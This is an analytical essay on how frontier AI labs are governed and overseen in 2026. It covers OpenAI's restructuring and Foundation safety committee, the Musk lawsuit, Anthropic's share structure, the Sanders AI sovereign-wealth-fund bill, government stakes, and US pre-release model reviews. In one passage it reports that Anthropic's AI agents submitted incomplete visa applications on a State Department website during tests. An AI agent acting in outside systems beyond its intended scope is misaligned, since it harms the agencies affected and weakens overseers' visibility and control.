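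On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation that reorganised its ownership. Investors exchanged interests with capped returns for ordinary shares, which have no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all returns above the cap. In exchange it received about a quarter of the company and a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Whether this was a good bargain for the Foundation depends on how large the profits become. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the new stake is worth much more than the old claim, because profits might never have reached the cap. If AI companies come to earn a large fraction of the world's income, the old claim would have been worth far more.

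The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions that included these:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
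- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must also be independent of the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

A majority of OpenAI's board can replace the company's chief executive. If the board refuses, the Foundation's directors can replace its members. A release is easier to delay at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because the Foundation's committee can stop it without persuading the executives or the company's board. OpenAI's shareholders have no procedure like Anthropic's for abolishing the controlling body. For its control to end, the Foundation would have to give up its own rights and warn officials who could take it to court.

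On paper, then, OpenAI's mission has better protection than Anthropic's. But when the recapitalisation closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can overrule the company only if most of these people, acting as Foundation directors, reject what they accepted as company directors. They could do so, since the two boards decide under different rules, but this still seems a weak check compared with a board of separate people. The requirement of two independent directors improves it only slightly.

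The agreement could also change. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made shares hard to sell at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a public offering in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. Any bargaining over the conditions would probably come when the company resumes those plans.

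### Musk's bid and lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started xAI, a direct competitor. In February 2025, an investor group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer.

The bid still mattered because OpenAI was then planning to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of the company. A public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to argue that that control was worth much less. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion and remained a charity. OpenAI called the bid a sham intended to disrupt its business.

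Gadinis explains in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* why ordinary companies find such an offer harder to refuse. Musk offered so much for Twitter that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh that concern against the price. OpenAI's nonprofit board was even freer to refuse because it had no shareholders.

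Musk had already sued OpenAI in California in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had promised to run it as a charity for the public's benefit and had then used it to enrich themselves and their investors. The claims that reached trial were breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company, had wanted to control it himself, and was now trying to slow a competitor.

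In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, but offered a fast trial. The case was tried in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The case shows how hard it is in practice to rely on a donor to protect a mission, because the donor has to notice that the mission is drifting and sue before the time limit runs out, even though the drift may take years. Since Musk lost on timing, the outcome does not show that OpenAI kept its founding promises or that a donor could never enforce them.

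### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not specify how much weight they must give each. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will generally accept any balance that a person of sound judgment could approve.

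Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue its directors for neglecting its mission. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Someone injured by an unsafe model may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the directors' neglect of the mission.

Going public therefore made Anthropic's purpose somewhat easier to enforce. After the listing the company was worth more than $1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost more than $20 billion, but a charity or a rich critic can now buy $2 million of shares and sue. The plaintiff would still have to show that the directors had not balanced the three interests at all, or had balanced them in a way no sensible person could defend. A shareholder who thought the company was spending too much on safety could sue under the same rule.

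Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are much smaller and their purposes seldom put billions of dollars at stake. Experts cited by Boston 25 News say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Directors who agree that AI should benefit humanity could still disagree about whether that means releasing a model this month.

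The legal form mainly protects directors who already want to follow the mission. It gives them a defence when they turn down money, but it rarely forces them to do so. If the board proposes it, a majority vote of shareholders can turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's purpose is therefore only about as secure as the trust's power over the board.

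The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's mission because a charity still controls the company. They are elected, which partly answers the complaint that nobody gave AI companies a mandate. They had unusually strong leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted them not to oppose a restructuring, but their offices have limited staff to monitor safety decisions from week to week. Anthropic did not begin as a charity, so it never needed this kind of approval from attorneys general.

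### Share prices and spending commitments

Tallarita's main objection concerns incentives. He told NPR that if Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit, its share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. Outside investors lack the votes to force a change, so the pressure would have to work through the people who have them, and those people own a great deal of stock. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects this wealth to change the company's culture.

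The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they care mainly about getting richer. But Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of the pledge, about $112 billion at the time, depends on the share price. So does the value of Anthropic's charitable fund. A founder who wanted none of the money personally would still know that a long delay might cost good causes billions. Generous people may find that harder to resist than an appeal to their own interests.

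Anthropic's spending commitments also give it a reason to move quickly. Of roughly $900 billion in commitments, however, only about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised the further $117 billion. It could pay for a delay of several months, even with no revenue from the delayed model. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, since Anthropic has ordered most of this computing power expecting its revenue to keep growing quickly.

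Losing ground to competitors is probably a stronger pressure than running out of cash. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones, and claims that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. It accepts outside evaluators inside the company, but treats the rest of Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development as something the industry must do together. That is reasonable if pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company. It also means that pursuing the mission, as Anthropic understands it, often calls for much the same speed as pursuing profit.

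Anthropic answers that commercial success gives it the means to be careful. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and said that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The prospectus also warns buyers that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning has some legal value, because investors who have read it will find it hard to complain later that a safety delay surprised them.

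These are promises about how people will use their power, while the share structure mostly determines who has it. If the founders remain as cautious as they say they are, the structure gives them unusual freedom to act cautiously. If they become less cautious, the trustees can replace a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can probably remove the trustees. A law requiring tests before release would apply regardless of who controlled the company.

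The public's share of the proceeds depends on the same people. Anthropic said before the offering that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, counting its own fund and the founders' and employees' pledges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company suggested the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and citizens who might benefit from the fund own no part of it and have no vote on what it gives away.

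## Public shareholdings in AI companies

If the state held shares in AI companies for its citizens, their income from AI would no longer depend on founders keeping a pledge. Supporters of public shareholdings argue that the public should receive part of the profits because AI companies trained their models on what generations of people wrote, drew and programmed. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* adds that if machines do more of the work, most new wealth will go to whoever owns them, so ownership has to spread. Supporters also argue that executives are making decisions that could cost people their jobs or put them in danger, so the public should have shareholder votes to stop them.

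Shares without votes are enough for someone who wants only income, but anyone who wants a say in the company needs votes, probably a great many, and may not care about dividends. Senator Bernie Sanders wants both income and a say, while OpenAI has proposed only income.

### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 Sanders published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill for the U.S. Senate. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on each large AI company, which the company would pay in its own stock. The company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. For example, a company with 800 non-voting and 200 voting shares would issue another 800 non-voting and 200 voting shares to the government. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

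The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, even one that loses money. The broad definition of AI covers data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A company with other businesses, such as Google or Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, and the tax would fall on the AI business. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this amounts to an entirely new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

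A commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would choose four members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and neither they nor their spouses could own any part of an AI company. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

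The commission would have to use its votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could pursue the five goals at the expense of the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told reporters that the commission could, for example, work to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

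With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority, such as a merger, but could not pass a proposal that every other shareholder opposed. In a listed company, many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win. Its power over the release of a model is harder to predict, because the board would normally make that decision and the commission's influence would depend on how many directors it could elect.

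The rule about classes could have odd results at Anthropic, because the founders' Class F and the trust's Class T each consist of a single share. To give the government half of each class, Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second share in each. The founders' company would be left with about 25% of the general vote. The trust and the government would each hold one of the two Class T shares, which choose most of the board, and the bill has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them.

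Roll Call said in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterms, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### Smaller stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper that it presents on the web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. It could buy shares in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. The paper's paragraph on the fund leaves open where the initial money would come from and does not mention voting rights. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

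Sam Altman has been more specific in private. He reportedly raised the idea with Trump in 2025 (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he wanted each leading American AI company to give 5% of its equity to a government fund. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government Amid IPO Race* relays that he had discussed this with Trump, two cabinet secretaries and Sanders, and that nobody knew whether the other companies would agree.

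A company may offer the state a 5% stake in the hope of avoiding the loss of 50%. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned his peers in June that supporters of nationalising the laboratories had the momentum (Fortune, 2026). Sanders told the Associated Press that executives like Altman might be trying to "buy off the public". They may be, but a self-interested offer could still be worth accepting if it were large enough.

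Trump has sounded interested in public shareholdings but has not committed to them. In early June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss it. Officials also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also notes that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

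On 23 November, CNBC asked Trump whether he had considered a US government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. He replied, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued," and added that it was probably not too late (IBTimes UK, *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, 2026).

The Sanders bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing the company among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had earlier included such funds in a list of policy ideas, as a response to dramatic job losses, but warned that the ideas were not necessarily its own views. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out responses to three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. Sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing appear only at the unprecedented level, alongside basic income, and Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers there. In his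 own essay that month, Dario Amodei suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

### What each person would receive

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* gives a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI. A 5% stake would then be worth $42.6 billion, and the same payout rate would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or $6 a person.

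| Public stake | Value | Paid out each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, paying 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Sanders's fund, paying 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic at mid-2026 valuations, paying 5% | $909 billion | $45 billion | $134 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic at November 2026 valuations, paying 5% | $118 billion | $5.9 billion | $17 |
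| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion, paying 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

A half share in the taxed companies would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion in mid-2026, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of the large cloud companies. The size of the cheque therefore depends heavily on how the bill defines AI, and would be $134 if the tax reached only OpenAI and Anthropic.

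Even the $1,030 depends on the companies paying large dividends, because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to all their shareholders, or 5% of their market value. Large American companies have lately paid a little over 1%. At 1%, everyone would get about $206, and less if Congress spent some of the fund on health care, education or housing, as the bill allows.

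Sanders cites Alaska as a precedent. The state has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, fell to $1,312 a year later, and is $1,200 for 2026. According to Fortune, the fund holds $91 billion, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, yet would supposedly pay a dividend nearly as large. Alaska can't pay more because its fund also supports the state budget. Alaskan politicians have fought for years over how to divide the money, and Congress probably would too.

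Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest the state's petroleum revenue, and the British magazine Prospect values it at well over $2 trillion. The fund supports the government's budget and does not make payments to individuals. It invests only outside Norway, so it never owns shares in domestic companies that Norwegian ministers might favour. An American AI fund could not copy that rule because the leading AI companies are American.

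Alaska and Norway spread their money across thousands of companies, while Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. Such concentration is usually poor investment practice, but here it could help protect people against lost wages. If AI takes over much of the work people do, the fund should be worth most when wages are lowest. If AI disappoints, the fund will shrink but people will still have their jobs. However, if a crash in AI shares causes a recession, people might lose their jobs and dividends together. OpenAI's diversified fund would be steadier but would pay less if AI replaced much human work, the outcome its supporters worry about most.

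A tax on profits could also raise money. Sanders told the Senate on 1 June that he was taxing stock because it was far more valuable than profits, according to Thomson Reuters. A shareholder can sell an unprofitable company's stock for cash, but Sanders's fund is meant to keep its shares and get its income from dividends, which companies pay mostly out of profits. His tax therefore has less of an advantage over a profits tax in raising income than it appears to, and its main advantage is the voting rights that come with the shares.

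### Intel and U.S. Steel

The Trump administration usually cites its stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Intel would give the government a tenth of the company. The government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, paying $8.9 billion for a stake of about 9.9%. Grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid provided $5.7 billion of the money, and a programme for secure chips provided the other $3.2 billion. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

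The government's stake has been a very good investment so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that its value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion in a sell-off, which is still more than four times what the government paid. The $20 billion drop shows how much a public dividend might fluctuate if it depended on a few companies. No household has received a cheque from the gain, which exists only on paper until the government sells.

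Many more deals followed. Mint counts 43, worth about $30 billion, and says nobody is in overall charge of the portfolio. Officials relied on the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and conversions of federal loans, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Analysts say the legal authority for parts of these arrangements is untested. During the 2008 financial crisis Congress voted for the government to buy stakes in banks, but it did not vote on the recent deals.

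The government's position at U.S. Steel is almost the reverse of its position at Intel. When it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in 2025, it received a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions but no meaningful income. The veto works, as the Illinois plant in R Street's example shows, but keeping the plant open may have benefited only its workers.

One share with a veto gave the government more formal control than a tenth of Intel did. A small stake in OpenAI would resemble the Intel stake. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, so a government with 5% of the shares could not elect anyone, even if those shares carried votes. Officials might still get what they want through informal pressure, but they can apply that without owning shares. Trump called for Tan's resignation before the government owned any of Intel, and the Commerce Department got Anthropic's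 Fable 5 withdrawn without owning any of Anthropic. Supporters of a small stake can fairly reply that it is meant to provide income and that ordinary laws should handle safety, but then they should not claim that it also gives the public a say.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government with shares in AI companies makes money when they grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that holds such shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

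Suppose officials want to delay an OpenAI model for six months of testing, and doing so would reduce the company's value by a tenth. At a valuation of $852 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. A government with a 50% stake would lose $42.6 billion, and might also have to explain to voters why their dividend was smaller.

The government already has some of this conflict because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% shareholding would add only a modest incentive, since it would entitle the government to 5% of after-tax profits, or about 4% of pre-tax profits. A 50% stake in each company would add a much larger one, bringing the government's total claim to about 60% of pre-tax profits.

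Unlike a tax that applies to every company, shares give the government a financial interest in particular ones. If it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that the government would run safety tests and award military contracts fairly. Altman's plan for all the leading companies to give the government the same percentage of their shares would mostly solve that problem, but it would not protect newcomers or the developers of free open-weight models, whose success could reduce the value of the government's holdings.

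Favouritism can also work in the other direction. Financial Express describes Altman's offer as an attempt to ease tensions with an administration that had reportedly delayed some advanced models over security concerns. If a company gives shares to officials who are deciding whether it may release a product, people will suspect a bargain even if there was none. A stake in Nvidia would create a similar problem by giving the government a reason to loosen the export controls that limit the company's sales. The government already takes a cut of some of those sales. Trump himself holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

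Sanders would guard against political favour through the commission, whose members could not own AI shares and would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules are sensible, but they might not stop the president from interfering. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members of other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although they had similar legal protection. If the commissioners kept their independence, voters would have little direct control over them, which weakens Sanders's claim that their decisions would be accountable to the public. Voters would still have more influence over the commission than they have over the boards of AI companies today.

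The commission would also own half of every competitor. The American Action Forum compares this to interlocking directorates, in which one person sits on the boards of rival firms. American antitrust law forbids them because they make it easy for rivals to cooperate against their customers. The bill bans the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all of the commission's directors have the same goals.

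The bill's ban on coordinating competitors may be a mistake on safety grounds. Each laboratory is reluctant to delay a model alone because its rivals will overtake it. An owner of half of each laboratory could ask all of them to wait, so that none would fall behind the others. But a joint delay would quite possibly count as coordinating competitors, so the bill would probably forbid it unless Congress added an exception for safety.

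### Losses, new investment and the courts

Sanders told the Associated Press that the government would lose no money even if AI shares crashed. He is right in a narrow sense, because the government would have paid nothing for them. The initial loss would fall on existing shareholders, including pension funds, whose stakes in each company would halve as soon as the tax took effect. After that, a crash would reduce the dividend and any public services that relied on it.

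Fortune called taking stakes in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That might describe a purchase like the Intel deal, in which public money went into the company, but not donated or taxed shares, for which the company receives nothing. The Sanders bill also bans using its fund to rescue failing AI companies. A later Congress could repeal the ban, and would be under strong pressure to do so if a bankruptcy threatened to wipe out part of everyone's dividend.

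The bill would also make it more expensive to raise money. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. If a company worth $900 billion, half owned by the government, raised $100 billion from new investors, they would expect to own a tenth of what was now a $1 trillion company. The government's half would rise from $450 billion to $500 billion, although it had invested nothing, and the older private owners' stake would fall from $450 billion to $400 billion.

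In effect, companies would pay the government $50 billion for permission to raise $100 billion. They would probably borrow more and build fewer data centres. People who think AI is advancing too fast may count this in the bill's favour, but slower growth would also reduce the dividends Sanders promises.

The bill might not survive in court. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on a few companies. Taxes on property are generally direct, but income taxes and excises (taxes on an activity) are exempt from the rule. The bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a 1909 excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax took 1% of a company's net income above a threshold, whereas this one would take half of the company regardless of its income. Opponents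 would argue that it is really a property tax, or a seizure without compensation. The Supreme Court has never ruled on anything quite like it, so the result is hard to predict.

A voluntary transfer like the one Altman suggested would avoid the question of what Congress may tax. But it would let the companies decide how much the public received, and so far they have mentioned 5%.

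## State direction of privately owned laboratories

A government can give orders to a company without owning shares in it, and an order is a more direct way to stop a dangerous release than a shareholding. Supporters of state direction want officials to make the final decision on a few matters, mainly who may use the most capable models, when a company may release them and how well it must guard the weights. Private owners would keep the profits and decide everything else.

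Governments already direct privately owned banks. A supervisor can stop a bank from paying dividends or entering a new line of business without owning shares in it, while investors still supply the capital and bear the losses. If governments directed AI laboratories in the same way, private investors would pay for the data centres, several laboratories would keep competing, and the government would not have a shareholder's interest in fast growth. Most of the additional powers that come with ownership, such as setting prices, would do little to prevent a cyberattack.

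A government may also want a laboratory to build something, such as a tool for finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. The power to block a release doesn't let officials compel this work. They need contracts and researchers willing to do it.

### An early forecast and its record

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described how the US government might come to control AI laboratories through what they called soft nationalisation. They expected the government to choose from thirteen groups of measures, which ranged from closer monitoring to vetting customers, limiting deployment and buying shares, and to add more as its worries about national security grew. They expected it to nationalise a laboratory outright only as a last resort. They thought it unlikely that Washington would gather the laboratories into one secret project, as others were predicting and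 as it had done with atomic scientists in the Second World War. The technology companies were worth trillions of dollars, their shareholders would resist in court, and a takeover might destroy the competition that had put the United States ahead.

Events have largely gone as Cheng and Katzke expected. In 2026 the US government tested models before release, vetted one company's customers, ordered another to cut off foreigners, and discussed taking shares, while the laboratories stayed in private hands. Cheng and Katzke also predicted that the government would not unilaterally slow American AI development. So far officials have delayed releases, but they have not publicly limited how much compute an American company may use for training.

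Cheng and Katzke were less accurate about China. They cited an estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind American ones, but by late 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on general capability. Restrictions on American laboratories therefore gain much less time than that estimate implied. Their scenarios also assumed the government would respond to each crisis with a considered package of measures. In practice officials improvised, and The Cairo Review predicts that government control will keep growing more through reactions to crises than through legislation.

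The forecast was fairly safe, since its thirteen broad groups of measures cover almost anything a worried government might do. Its boldest claim was that the government would stop short of ownership, and two years is a short time in which to test that. Sceptics reply that lawsuits and share prices are obstacles only while officials think of AI as a normal industry. A government that expected AI to far surpass human ability soon would probably find a way round them. This argument is hard to refute because nobody has yet seen how a government that alarmed would act.

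### Three kinds of control

The Cairo Review divides the path towards state control into three stages, which it calls visibility, conditional permission and operational integration.

Visibility means that officials know what the laboratories are building, through reports, accident notices and tests. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, could examine major new models before and after their release, but the companies still decided what to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover every frontier laboratory.

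At the conditional permission stage, a company needs officials' agreement before it releases a model or serves certain customers. The clearest American example is OpenAI's June 2026 launch of its GPT-5.6 models, which at first only government-cleared customers could use.

Operational integration means the state uses a laboratory's models in its own work and helps direct that work. It can include classified versions of a model, priority access to chips and electricity, and company staff inside government agencies. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed software engineers in the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to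 their staff.

Governments do not have to go through these stages in order. Anthropic's Claude was running in classified systems before officials vetted the customers of any commercial model, so a state can depend heavily on a model while having little say over its release. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable.

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could move Washington towards operational integration or beyond it:

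- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or have no independent way to evaluate it.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and a power to override the developer.
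- China makes a breakthrough, or a rival appears to have combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public came close to meeting the capability trigger. A mild case of lost visibility followed when, between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests (MeriTalk, 2026, citing The New York Times). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to consider making companies report such incidents. Officials who had been caught unawares asked for more information but did not ask to run anything. One small incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trigger may lead a government to close the particular gap it has noticed rather than move up a stage.

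### The June order and the voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer passed it to anyone else, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. The signed order allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

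*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out how the review should work. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.

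The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design the scheme, but not developers. It expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a participating developer that thought its treatment unfair could not sue under the order.

The tests measure only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a biological virus would apparently fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service adds that a major developer could decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about the best models would attract spies and hackers.

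The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of NIST, already tests models for the Commerce Department. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that reviews under the order may build on this work. The order does not let CAISI block a model that does badly, so its findings matter only if the developer acts on them or other government officials use them to pressure the developer.

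### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI's launch came before the agencies had finished designing the scheme. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

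OpenAI agreed, and opened a preview to about 20 partners on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of possible customers and the officials gave their views. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

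OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had limited the preview at the government's request. The public therefore waited 13 days for access. It's unclear how much of that delay OpenAI would have chosen anyway, since it also planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. The company also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light for the wider launch. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that companies alone decided the timing of releases. This accurately described the June order. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing a request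 might lead to an order.

Officials presented the finished review scheme to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but it remained voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from people who knew about it. The scheme reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, although one source said officials had not clearly defined either term. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

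That last rule could discourage companies from taking part. Laboratories use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a company that submitted a model might lose much of its help for up to 30 days. Companies could limit the disruption by submitting models late, and officials reportedly told them to submit versions as close to launch as possible. But by then a dangerous model could have been in use inside the company for months.

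The scheme also seems to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that these include the Chinese releases that most worry Washington. The omission makes some practical sense, since a Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to submit its models to the NSA, but it means the review covers only companies that were already fairly willing to cooperate.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams for this purpose, have an independent committee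 oversee those teams, and work with independent auditors.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump calls it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates.

| What the companies agreed to do | By |
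|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

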